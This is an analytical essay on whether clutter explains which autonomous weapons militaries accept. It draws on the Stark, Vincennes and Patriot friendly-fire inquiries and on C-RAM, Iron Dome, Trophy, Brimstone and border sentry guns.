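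A missile attack on a ship is fast and also endangers the crew, so it is hard to tell whether speed or self-defence explains why automatic engagement was accepted at sea. Attacks by small boats could help distinguish the two explanations, because a boat also endangers the crew but usually leaves more time to identify it. The War Zone reports that later versions of the Phalanx have cameras, which help the gun hit surface craft and let the crew identify a target by sight. This fits the speed explanation slightly better, because self-defence alone would give the crew no reason to identify a target before firing.

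The type of target matches the outcomes better than the other explanations do. Most states have banned only one weapon in the table, the one that targets people. At the ICRC's meeting, one participant argued that missile-defence systems weren't "lethal" weapons because they attack objects. That distinction is less convincing for ships and submarines, since a single sea mine can kill far more people than a landmine. The type of target also can't explain why the law treats drifting mines more strictly than anchored ones.

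Automatic engagement under water was probably accepted partly because it received little scrutiny. UNIDIR notes that undersea operations are harder to observe than those on land or in the air, and that by 2015 policymakers had paid relatively little attention to autonomy at sea. Sparrow and Lucas expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea attacks a commercial ship or, worse, a passenger ship. If they are right, much of the present tolerance depends on there having been no notorious accident. Such an accident is less likely in empty water, but it is also less likely when the weapons are kept in storage.

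Emptiness alone does not explain the history of these seven weapons, but seven cases are too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

### The waters that navies fight over

UNIDIR accepts that most of the sea contains no people or ships. But it objects that the most strategic parts, such as the Red Sea and the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, will be crowded or contested. It compares the sea to outer space, which is vast and mostly empty, although satellites crowd into a few useful orbits.

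Paolo and colleagues found that half of all vessel activity occurs in under 3% of the coastal waters they studied. About 90% of world trade travels by sea, and navies fight over ports, straits and shipping routes largely because merchant ships use them. The average clutter across the whole ocean therefore understates what a weapon is likely to encounter in a war.

UNIDIR's objection is strongest against weapons that attack surface ships and weaker against CAPTOR, which could lie beneath a busy shipping lane without reacting to the traffic. But the number of objects that resemble its targets can grow. At the ICRC's meeting, one participant suggested that autonomy might be easier to develop at sea because it was less cluttered than land. Another replied that this was less and less true, as more civilian vehicles do scientific and industrial work there. UNIDIR warns that new uncrewed craft may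 appear faster than navies can catalogue their acoustic signatures, and that a ship's own signature changes with wear and repairs. A mine that can't receive updates would keep using the signature library it was laid with.

### Distinction and freedom of navigation

Sparrow and Lucas accept much of the clutter argument. They say that the sea has fewer potential targets than the land, and that radar and sonar separate military from civilian vessels better than sensors separate targets in land warfare. They expect that if machines ever manage distinction anywhere, they will manage it on and under the sea.

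Sparrow and Lucas still find four cases very difficult: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too badly damaged to fight, and merchant ships that may be carrying enemy troops. Any of these can arise with a single vessel in sight, so an empty sea doesn't make them easier. A navy could avoid attacking neutral warships by letting the weapon attack only vessels that are firing, but this would make it much less useful for ambushes or for closing off an area. Sparrow and Lucas imagine that ships could signal surrender with a radio beacon that any autonomous weapon would recognise. An officer might normally stop and search a merchant ship, but an uncrewed weapon is unlikely to be able to do this.

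The openness of the sea also makes distinction harder in one way. The sea has few landmarks or boundaries, so it is harder than on land to keep civilians and combatants apart. Merchant ships and ferries keep sailing during wars because countries depend on them.

An empty sea can even make a lawful attack more deadly, because sailors who abandon ship far from land may die unless someone picks them up. Seafarers therefore have a strong duty to rescue one another, including enemies once the fighting is over. Nobody expects this of a cruise missile, but Sparrow and Lucas think a large armed vessel without a crew might have to carry life rafts or emergency beacons to release, even though this could give away its position.

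On the high seas, Sparrow and Lucas worry mainly about freedom of navigation, the right of all ships to use international waters. An autonomous weapon that almost never attacked the wrong ship might still frighten shipping away from a wide area. They argue that this fear matters even if it is exaggerated, because the right exists to sustain trade, and trade depends on crews being willing to sail. They still expect governments to allow the weapons eventually, as happened with submarines.

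Their argument is a problem for anyone who uses traffic counts to justify such a weapon. If ships stay away because they know the weapon is there, the count will fall and the area will look more suitable. The lost traffic would be part of the harm, so a navy would need to use traffic from before it announced the weapon as its baseline.

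## What has gone wrong in coastal waters and shared airspace?

In crowded waters and airspace, forces have shot down aircraft that posed no threat and failed to fire on one that did. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly jets over Iraq. In 1987 the American frigate Stark never fired at an Iraqi fighter that launched two missiles at it, and 37 of its crew died. Official inquiries into these cases recorded what was nearby, what the sensors showed and how the decision whether to fire was made. They are the best public evidence on whether clutter or automation was to blame.

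### The gun on the Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf, where Iraq and Iran were attacking ships as part of their war. An Iraqi Mirage fighter turned towards the ship and launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles. Iraq was practically an American ally at the time, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats the attack as a mistake. If so, the pilot made the first misidentification that night.

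An American radar plane reported the Mirage at about 8 p.m., more than an hour before it fired. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in his absence, to keep a close eye on it. The Navy's formal investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018, a copy with the opinions blacked out) reconstructs the last few minutes. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send the jet a standard warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. At 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship from about 60 kilometres away. Nobody in the control room noticed the turn until 9:07, the minute the pilot fired. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for something on the surface. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

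According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx close-in gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. On this account, the captain gave up automatic engagement because of clutter, and his crew suffered as a result.

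The investigation found instead that the gun was in stand-by for the whole attack, and that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior weapons technician switched it even to manual mode. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet almost twenty minutes before the missiles hit, without telling the officers on watch, and had not returned.

Traffic is a reason to prefer manual mode to automatic, but it isn't a reason to leave the gun in stand-by. In manual mode the gun's radar should still have sounded an alarm, according to sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. The visible findings of the investigation don't explain the choice of mode. The captain said within days that traffic was the reason for the ship's normal practice, which is decent evidence, but traffic explains only part of what happened that night.

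An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel would have been derelict to use automatic mode, given how many friendly aircraft flew in the region. Industry sources disagreed, saying a crew could set the gun to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship anyway. The missiles came from near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clearer view. The gun began to search even in stand-by, the Naval Institute says, but nothing indicates that it detected the missiles. It had also intermittently failed one of its operating tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration for eight weeks.

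In manual mode, the operator would have had to act very quickly. The Phalanx could destroy a missile only within about a mile, and an Exocet, flying at about 600 miles an hour, covers a mile in about six seconds. An alarm at longer range would have given the operator more time to prepare, but not much more time to shoot.

The inquiry mainly blamed people. It concluded that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Brindel replied that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. The investigators thought the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported.

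Clutter still affected the crew in ways that had little to do with the gun. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship, so each new flight looked harmless. By the rule of three, however, the crew could conclude only that the chance of an attack was below about 1% per mission. The main operator of the radar-detection equipment had turned off its audible missile alarm because he found that it went off too easily and distracted him. A few minutes before the attack, a sailor was reporting a vessel that seemed to be heading almost straight for the Stark, but a second radar later showed that it didn't exist.

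Three days earlier, a Mirage had approached the American destroyer Coontz in the same way. The ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. An alert crew could evidently prepare a defence without relying on an automatic gun. But the pilot never turned towards the Coontz, so nobody knows whether those preparations would have stopped an Exocet.

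### The Vincennes and the airliner

After the attack on the Stark, the US military revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf and stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Less than fourteen months after the attack, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz with about 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually detailed because the ship's Aegis system had recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed.

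Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. In a single week, at least 1,775 airline flights, or about 250 a day, passed through one regional control centre. The investigators noted that most of these flights were fairly easy to identify because they flew high and came nowhere near Iran. The few that took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both airliners and fighters, were harder to identify.

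Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the investigation lists eight F-14 patrols from the airfield between 25 June and 2 July, about one a day. Ten civilian flights were due to leave on 3 July. Without other evidence, an aircraft taking off there was roughly ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. American ships in the Gulf had first received airline schedules from their own headquarters on 28 June, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the schedule.

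The captain, Will Rogers, did have other evidence. His ship and another were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attack, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the sharp turn needed to use the other at 30 knots made the ship heel over.

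The radar correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. Early in the flight, though, a sailor also picked up a military code, once, that the crew associated with F-14s. It most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal, and the operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield instead of following the airliner. The crew apparently attributed one aircraft's signal to another, which can only happen when more than one aircraft is within range.

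From then on, most of the team treated the contact as an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. A petty officer began reporting over the ship's voice circuit that the aircraft was descending towards them, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The medical team the investigators consulted thought stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain this, meaning that a person convinced of one story may reject data that contradict it. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display. The ship's large shared screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

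Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) unless the aircraft turned away, but held off when it reached that distance. The crew kept sending radio warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, he turned the firing key, and two missiles hit it roughly 15 kilometres from the ship. Aegis had an automatic mode, but in this case a person misidentified the airliner and Rogers made the decision to fire.

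Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mostly blamed Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He thought Rogers had acted reasonably and that Aegis had worked as designed, since its makers had never claimed it could identify aircraft types. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, was harder on the crew and issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser. The secretary of defence had the letter withdrawn after Crowe objected.

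Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the crew's misreading mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an attacker could have faked every sign that the plane was an airliner, for example by flying in a civilian corridor or sending a civilian code. If Crowe was right, accurate reporting would probably not have saved Flight 655, and almost any airliner from Bandar Abbas that flew towards a ship in a fight and didn't answer the radio could have been shot down too.

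Relying on radio calls was also dangerous in crowded airspace. On 8 June 1988 another American ship, the Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

Crowe blamed geography for part of the problem. The main advantage of Aegis was its long-range radar, which gives a crew time to gather information, but that advantage is of little use against an aircraft that takes off 87 kilometres away and flies straight towards the ship. He still supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the strait, because Iran had missiles on the coast that could reach a ship within seconds of launch. The nearby coast therefore made targets harder to identify and a fast weapon more valuable, and the clutter argument covers only the first effect.

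### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is the case most directly relevant to automation. According to the psychologist John Hawley, writing for the American think tank CNAS (2017), it was one of the first American weapons in combat that could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, considered them a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight and probably the ninth.

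But Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter and a British one, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, an American pilot bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked his jet. The Board says the system classified one of the downed jets as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

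The Board found three main weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships shared little of what each could detect, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

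That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, which didn't come. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition pilots flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board describes this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, which is roughly right (the figures give about 4,600). But the ratio counts flights across the whole campaign, not aircraft in view at the same time. A jet that flew twice a day for a month would count 60 times, and no single battery could have observed every sortie. The clutter ratio at one battery could therefore have been much lower or higher.

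Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is a small error rate, about one in 20,000. But the batteries made only 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly jets, so 18% of their engagements were wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

It isn't clear exactly how the decision to fire was made in each case, because the Board's full report is classified. The public summary describes the protocol in general but doesn't give the mode each battery was in when it fired. The software certainly misclassified the jets, and the operators certainly worked under a protocol that encouraged them to accept its output, but it is harder to say whether a person could have stopped either shot.

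The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system, sharing more information between units, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures depend on each other. An operator who has only Patriot's own radar and a faulty identification signal can do little more than recheck the data that caused the software's error. And a corridor protects a pilot only if the people deciding whether to fire treat it as good evidence that the aircraft isn't hostile, which the crew of the Vincennes did not do.

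### Gettysburg and Kuwait

More recent losses suggest that better technology has not solved the problem. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, which carries Aegis as the Vincennes did, mistook two American F/A-18s for cruise missiles and shot one of them down. The Navy released its report on the incident a year later.

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If they are right, this would be another example of a person failing to tell friend from enemy in shared airspace, not evidence about automatic air defence. Someone who only counted friendly-fire losses could easily attribute it to an automatic system by mistake. Press reports are weaker evidence than an inquiry's findings, however, so neither side should rely much on the case.

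### Human and automatic error

The three older cases differ in where the identification failed.

| Case | Sensors and software | People | Who or what fired? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stark, 1987 | Tracked the jet, but gave no clear warning of the missiles | Knew the jet was Iraqi, but missed its turn towards the ship | Nobody on the ship |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Mistook it for a descending F-14 | The captain |
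| Patriot, 2003 | Classified two friendly jets as missiles | Trained to trust the software | Batteries under a largely automatic protocol |

The incidents in this section don't support the view that automation alone makes weapons dangerous in clutter. The Vincennes crew had accurate data, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that they concluded a slow, climbing airliner was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending to attack.

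A machine that applied a fixed rule to the same data might have held its fire, depending on how somebody had written the rule beforehand. Flight 655 would not have matched a rule that required a descending aircraft or excluded anything with a civilian code. But if the rule covered any unidentified aircraft that was approaching and didn't answer the radio, the machine would have fired too, perhaps sooner, since Rogers let the aircraft come well inside the distance at which he had said he would shoot.

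It is hard to write a narrow enough rule, and a narrow target profile protects aircraft only when the software can reliably measure whether they fit it. The industry sources who discussed the Stark suggested having the gun respond only to things that moved like a rocket. But an Exocet flies at 600 miles an hour, or about 520 knots, and the Vincennes investigators recorded that Iranian F-14s reached 500 to 550 knots during interceptions. The gun would also have to use height, size or some other feature to tell them apart. Patriot crews in Iraq had an even narrower job on paper, which was to stop ballistic missiles and defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no air-defence role, but the system still engaged two jets.

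Human supervisors can share one another's errors, just as similar sensors can. Three other people on the Vincennes agreed with the petty officer that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. They may have relied on what they heard the petty officer say. Similarly, a Patriot operator who has learned to trust the software may accept its classification without forming a separate judgment.

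People have access to context that a target profile leaves out, and this can help or harm. The Coontz's crew used it well when they prepared for a possible attack without firing at a jet that was probably harmless. On the Stark, months of harmless flights encouraged the crew to relax. The gunboats, the holiday warning and the newly arrived F-14s made the Vincennes's crew more likely to expect an attack.

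The Stark and the Vincennes also show why it is hard to correct one kind of mistake without causing more of the other. The rules before May 1987 allowed a captain to defend his ship before it was hit, but the Naval Institute thinks the wider atmosphere encouraged restraint. After 37 sailors died on the Stark, the US military emphasised self-defence. That made a repeat of the Stark less likely, but it probably also made captains more likely to fire on a non-target. The new emphasis does not by itself explain the deaths on Flight 655, because the surface battle was unusual and the crew misread their data. But Crowe cited the revised rules and the memory of the Stark to explain why Rogers's decision was reasonable.

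In each case, ambiguous aircraft were nearby and the people or machines had too little time or information to tell them apart. Clutter was not the only cause. Bad identification equipment, stress, poor communication and absent operators all contributed, and the Japanese destroyer Yugiri hit the wrong aircraft in a nearly empty sky. But clutter makes these other failures much more dangerous. A faulty identification signal, for example, matters far more when thousands of friendly flights pass the battery.

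This makes it harder to rely on supervision as a substitute for an empty environment. A captain who switches off automatic mode in a crowded strait must then make the same identification with less time to react. The ship is safer only if its crew can tell targets from non-targets better than the machine can under those conditions, which the Vincennes crew could not do. Switching to manual probably makes most sense in long quiet periods, which made up much of the 2003 campaign, and least sense during a heavy missile attack.

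### Why no failure rate follows

Comparing the number of these disasters caused by people with the number caused by machines would mean very little, because uneventful nights are rarely examined. Governments investigate an attack that kills dozens of people, but they have little reason to investigate a night when a gun was in automatic mode and nothing happened, or when a captain left it in manual and no missile came.

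We know about two of the smaller incidents largely by luck. The Halyburton's near-accident left a record because air traffic controllers in Dubai protested and the American embassy had to apologise. The Coontz's careful handling of the Mirage attracted attention because another Mirage hit the Stark three days later. There may have been many similar encounters, good and bad, that nobody outside the ships heard about.

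Estimating how often automatic engagement goes wrong would require knowing how many hours the weapons spent in automatic mode, how many non-targets they detected in that time, and how often a person stopped them. Three wrong engagements in the public record, for example, would mean an error rate of 1% if the weapons had detected 300 non-targets, but one in a million if they had detected 3 million. Calculating a comparable rate for human decisions would also require a count of the airliners that crews correctly left alone, which was about 250 a day in the Gulf in 1988.

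Patriot is a partial exception, because the Defense Science Board published both the number of sorties and the number of missiles. But the rate of one in 20,000 comes from one campaign, with one version of the software and an identification system known to be faulty. People remember the campaign partly because of the accidents, so its rate is probably worse than that of deployments in which no friendly aircraft was lost. The rate also reflects both the software's errors and what the operators did or failed to do.

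The inquiries have gaps. Iran gave the American investigators neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage of Flight 655, and those investigators were examining the conduct of their own armed forces. The Navy has blacked out the Stark investigators' opinions. The findings about blame therefore deserve more caution than the findings about what was in the air, though none of this makes the recorded radar tracks or the timeline unreliable.

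## Does automatic engagement fail on land and in towns?

On land, armed forces accept automatic engagement in some very crowded places and avoid it in some nearly empty ones, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if clutter decided the matter. Tanks with defences that fire automatically drive through towns, and automatic systems intercept rockets over cities. Yet on the border between the two Koreas, where few civilians go, a soldier reportedly still decides whether a sentry gun fires.

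The difference seems to come mainly from what the weapons attack. A mortar shell moves like almost nothing else and carries no people. A pickup truck full of insurgents looks like any other, and a person on foot could be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

### Mortar shells

In 2004, American forces in Iraq asked for a defence against the rockets and mortar shells hitting their bases. They got C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which connects warning radars and a command computer to a land version of the Phalanx gun. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described it at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting. A commander decides when to switch it on, watches it and can switch it off. While it is on, it detects, selects and attacks shells by itself. Hall called it semi-autonomous, but in this mode it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

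Software can recognise a mortar shell by its path, because only gravity and the air act on it after it leaves the tube. Ignoring air resistance, a shell at height h, with horizontal speed v and downward speed w, will land after

t = (√(w² + 2gh) − w) / g

seconds and v·t metres further on, where g is 9.8. Suppose the radar finds a shell at 500 metres, falling at 70 metres a second and moving forward at 120. It will land in about 5.2 seconds, roughly 630 metres away. A real system also has to allow for air resistance and measurement error. If the measured forward speed is wrong by 5%, the predicted impact point moves by about 30 metres, so the defended area needs a margin around it.

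Cars, birds and airliners don't move like a falling shell. A shell gains almost 10 metres a second of downward speed every second, while an airliner in level flight gains none, so after three seconds of tracking their downward speeds differ by nearly 30 metres a second. Thousands of people and vehicles may be under the shell's path, but their false-declaration rate is close to zero, so even a very high clutter ratio produces few wrong engagements.

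The predicted impact point provides a second check. A shell that will land in an empty field needs no response, and neither does one that the base's own artillery has fired, because it is heading away from the base.

Aircraft need separate protection because the gun's rounds could hit one behind the shell. C-RAM's computer receives updated flight paths for civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. This protects an aircraft only if the computer has its correct path, so a medical helicopter that diverts without telling anyone could still be in the line of fire.

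Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air, which greatly reduces the danger on the ground but may not remove it. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a two-second burst fires 150 rounds. If 1% of them failed to self-destruct (an invented figure), one or two live rounds would fall to the ground after each burst.

A speaker told the ICRC's meeting that nobody had reported a "collateral-damage" incident in 11 years, and Hall said C-RAM had shot down projectiles in hundreds of attacks. That is a good record, but hundreds of attacks are too few to rule out a small risk. If the system had fired in 300 attacks, for example, the rule of three would only put the chance of an incident below about 1% per attack. The record also depends on people reporting the damage, and a resident near a base who finds a hole in the roof after an attack may not know which side's ammunition made it.

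Someone at the meeting also asked whether a person would have time to intervene, and was told that C-RAM operates for limited periods. This reduces the number of aircraft that pass while the gun is on, but it doesn't give the crew longer to examine a particular shell. A mortar shell fired from three kilometres away is in the air for about 25 seconds, and the gun engages it near the end of its flight.

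### Interceptions over a city

Israel's Iron Dome uses missiles to intercept rockets over populated areas. It too predicts where each rocket will land, and does not fire at those heading for open ground. Accounts differ on whether an operator must approve each launch. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer who spoke at the ICRC's meeting, classed it as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets.

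The impact point matters because an interception can itself hurt people. Let H be the expected number of casualties if the rocket lands, p the chance of stopping it, and D the expected casualties from debris and from the interceptor. Without an interception, the expected harm is H. With one, it is (1 − p)·H + D. Firing therefore reduces the harm only if

D < p·H

Suppose p is 0.9, D is 0.02 and the rocket is heading for an apartment block, where H is 0.5. Firing cuts the expected casualties from 0.5 to 0.07. If the rocket is heading for a field, where H is 0.001, firing raises them from 0.001 to about 0.02. The values other than p are invented, but they show how a town can make an interception more justified, because H rises along with the number of people under the debris.

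The calculation adds up casualties regardless of who they are. The people Iron Dome endangers are mostly the people it protects, whereas C-RAM often protected foreign soldiers inside a base while its stray rounds could fall on Iraqis outside. The same value of D is therefore harder to justify to those Iraqis than to the people Iron Dome protects.

The value of 0.9 for p comes from Lele, who put Iron Dome's success rate at about 90%. A success rate against rockets doesn't show how often the system mistakes something else for a rocket. According to the ICRC's summary, a speaker said Iron Dome had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. In a written summary, Lele says the controller can tell friendly aircraft from incoming threats. Both could be true if it usually can but sometimes fails. The ICRC does not report that Iron Dome fired on any of these aircraft, but if it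 did, the harm could be as great as when Patriot batteries hit friendly jets in 2003. People have therefore accepted Iron Dome for some reason other than its mistakes being harmless.

Drones are harder for software to handle than rockets. They can fly level and turn, so the software can't recognise them by a falling path or predict where they will land. A slow drone may also resemble a bird or a light aircraft. A crew that widens the target profile to include drones therefore loses much of the protection against misidentification that the rocket's distinctive motion provided.

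### A tank in a street

Trophy is an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar detects incoming rockets and missiles, and its computer calculates whether each one would hit the vehicle. If so, Trophy fires a burst of small metal balls at the incoming weapon. The speaker who described Trophy to the ICRC's meeting said crews normally leave it on for a whole journey. The speaker also said it had been in use for five years by then and nobody had reported civilian casualties.

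A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 50 metres away at 150 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. No supervisor can check the target in that time, so protection for non-targets depends entirely on the target profile and the decision to switch the system on. The profile is very narrow. An object must be fast, close and on course to hit the protected vehicle, so a passing car or a running child doesn't match it.

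Trophy can injure people standing next to the vehicle even when it identifies its target correctly. The metal balls it fires at the grenade may hit soldiers on foot or residents in a doorway. The short range of the burst limits the danger, but a crew driving through a crowded market still has a reason to switch Trophy off, although the grenade could also hurt those bystanders.

The usual explanation for tolerating such systems doesn't fit Trophy well. In *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on autonomous weapons. It describes automatic defences against military objects as having a fixed base and constant human monitoring, and as working in predictable places that are "relatively uncluttered with a very low risk of civilian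 harm". Trophy moves around, works in towns, and reacts too fast for a person monitoring it to stop a shot. C-RAM has a fixed base and a crew, but the area around a base near Baghdad is cluttered. The low risk of civilian harm seems to come more from what these systems shoot at than from where they operate.

The need for speed explains why armies want Trophy to fire by itself. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics researcher, told a House of Lords committee that modern missile systems are "almost necessarily autonomous" because events happen so fast. But speed doesn't explain why armies consider automatic fire safe, since a fast decision about a badly defined target would only produce mistakes more quickly.

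### Why Brimstone got a laser

Brimstone, a British missile that fast jets use against vehicles, is a harder test because its targets have people in them. It dates back to the Cold War, when the Royal Air Force (RAF) expected to face a much larger Soviet tank force protected by anti-aircraft guns. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, the RAF wanted a completely autonomous missile and chose Brimstone mainly because pilots could release it from a safe distance. The autonomy was meant to protect aircrew rather than to deal with targets too fast for a person to identify.

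*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland 2006), a set of slides from April 2006 by a squadron weapons specialist, describes how the original version worked. The missile carried a small radar that detected and classified vehicles as it flew. It was given points at which to start searching, stop searching, and destroy itself if it had found nothing. Missiles fired in a salvo could each take a different vehicle in a column, or spread out over an area. In trials in 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit. This is good evidence about the detection rate, but not about how the missile would respond to a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

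Mulholland, an RAF specialist, listed "urban environments" under future work on the radar's software a year before the RAF asked for the missile to be changed. Mulholland evidently thought the missile still needed work for use in towns.

Brimstone changed after an urgent request in 2007 for a second seeker that follows a laser spot, according to the American think tank CSIS. A person keeps the laser on the chosen target, and the missile flies to the reflection. This "dual-mode" version entered service at the end of 2008, first over Iraq and then over Afghanistan.

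Official statements from the time explain this only in general terms. In June 2008, FlightGlobal quoted the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, as saying the new seeker would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence said it would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment. Neither statement mentions civilians or rules of engagement. The parliamentary answers that Think Defence and Flight International cite are about costs and technical faults.

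The trade press was more specific. FlightGlobal's own explanation was that keeping a person involved would reduce mistaken attacks and collateral damage. In 2011 it wrote that the radar seeker had been incompatible with the rules of engagement, and that the laser added the required ability to identify targets positively. Defense Media Network wrote that a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents have much the same radar signature, and that the rules required a person to watch the attack until impact. *Brimstone* (2018), a datasheet from the manufacturer, MBDA, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

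*RAF armourers ensure strike missions continue in Libya*, an RAF account from the 2011 war, comes closest to official confirmation. It says government forces were often in the streets of towns, close to the civilians the coalition was trying to protect, and gives this as the reason for using dual-mode Brimstone and a guided bomb. That explains the choice of weapon in 2011, but not necessarily the decision to build dual-mode Brimstone four years earlier.

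The second reason for the laser was that the original radar looked for armoured vehicles, which the RAF's enemies in Afghanistan seldom had. Even if there had been no civilians there, the original missile would have had few targets. According to Think Defence, one pilot on the new missile's first operational flight said he could now engage people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. MBDA recommends using the laser alone for stationary targets that show up poorly on radar.

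Clutter and the rules on positive identification were probably the main reason the RAF added laser guidance to Brimstone, but the evidence for this comes mostly from journalists and the manufacturer. The timing supports this explanation, since the manufacturer had offered a laser-guided version in 2000 and the ministry took no action until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan exposed the need. The laser also cost only about £10 million to develop, against £370 million for the original missile, so the RAF did not have to think autonomy very dangerous to find the change worthwhile.

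### What the RAF kept

The RAF kept the automatic mode. Flight International reported that most British Brimstones still had only the original radar seeker after the upgrade. Crews of the dual-mode version could choose between modes in the cockpit, and MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement". For fast targets in cluttered surroundings, the datasheet recommends a mode that combines radar with the laser, so the missile is guided by both a person's choice of vehicle and its own sensor.

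The RAF used both methods against armoured vehicles in Libya in 2011. In July, one missile destroyed a tank hiding in a town alleyway without damaging the buildings around it, according to Think Defence. Crews had fired Brimstone only singly and with laser guidance until September, when NATO found a large concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha. Crews then fired about two dozen missiles in a radar-guided salvo, each at a separate target. *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, a government news story from 2011, calls this the first use of the technique in action. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the RAF thought it had probably hit more.

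Sebha was inhabited, and the aircraft went there because of reports that troops were shelling civilians. But a concentration of armour makes the clutter ratio low even if some civilian vehicles are nearby. With 30 armoured vehicles and three civilian trucks in the search area, r would be 0.1. In the alleyway there was only one tank, so every other vehicle in the neighbourhood added 1 to r.

It is debatable whether the missiles at Sebha selected their own targets in the relevant sense. People found the formation and decided to attack it, and the missiles divided the vehicles among themselves. By the test the chair of the United Nations group gave in 2026, people therefore determined the targets. A missile that searched a road for any armoured vehicle would be a clearer case of autonomy.

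### Guns on closed borders

Among land weapons, the clutter argument should apply best to sentry guns. Armed forces put them where fences, mines or patrols keep people out, so anyone who appears there is unusual.

South Korean companies have developed such guns for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Amoroso and Tamburrini list one of them, the Super aEgis II, as an autonomous weapon. Its maker told the BBC in 2015 that the gun could originally fire by itself, but that customers worried about mistakes had asked for safeguards. A participant at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said the Korean guns did not select and attack targets autonomously, because a person had to launch the attack by remote control.

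Israel installed a similar system, Sentry Tech, along its border with Gaza. Its sensors detect people and help to identify them, and an operator at a distant control station decides whether to fire. Someone at the meeting asked whether it could also fire autonomously, and the speaker replied that it was only used by remote control. That answer describes how the army used the gun but leaves open whether it could fire autonomously. Both statements are ten years old and come from a discussion in which governments had an interest in appearing careful.

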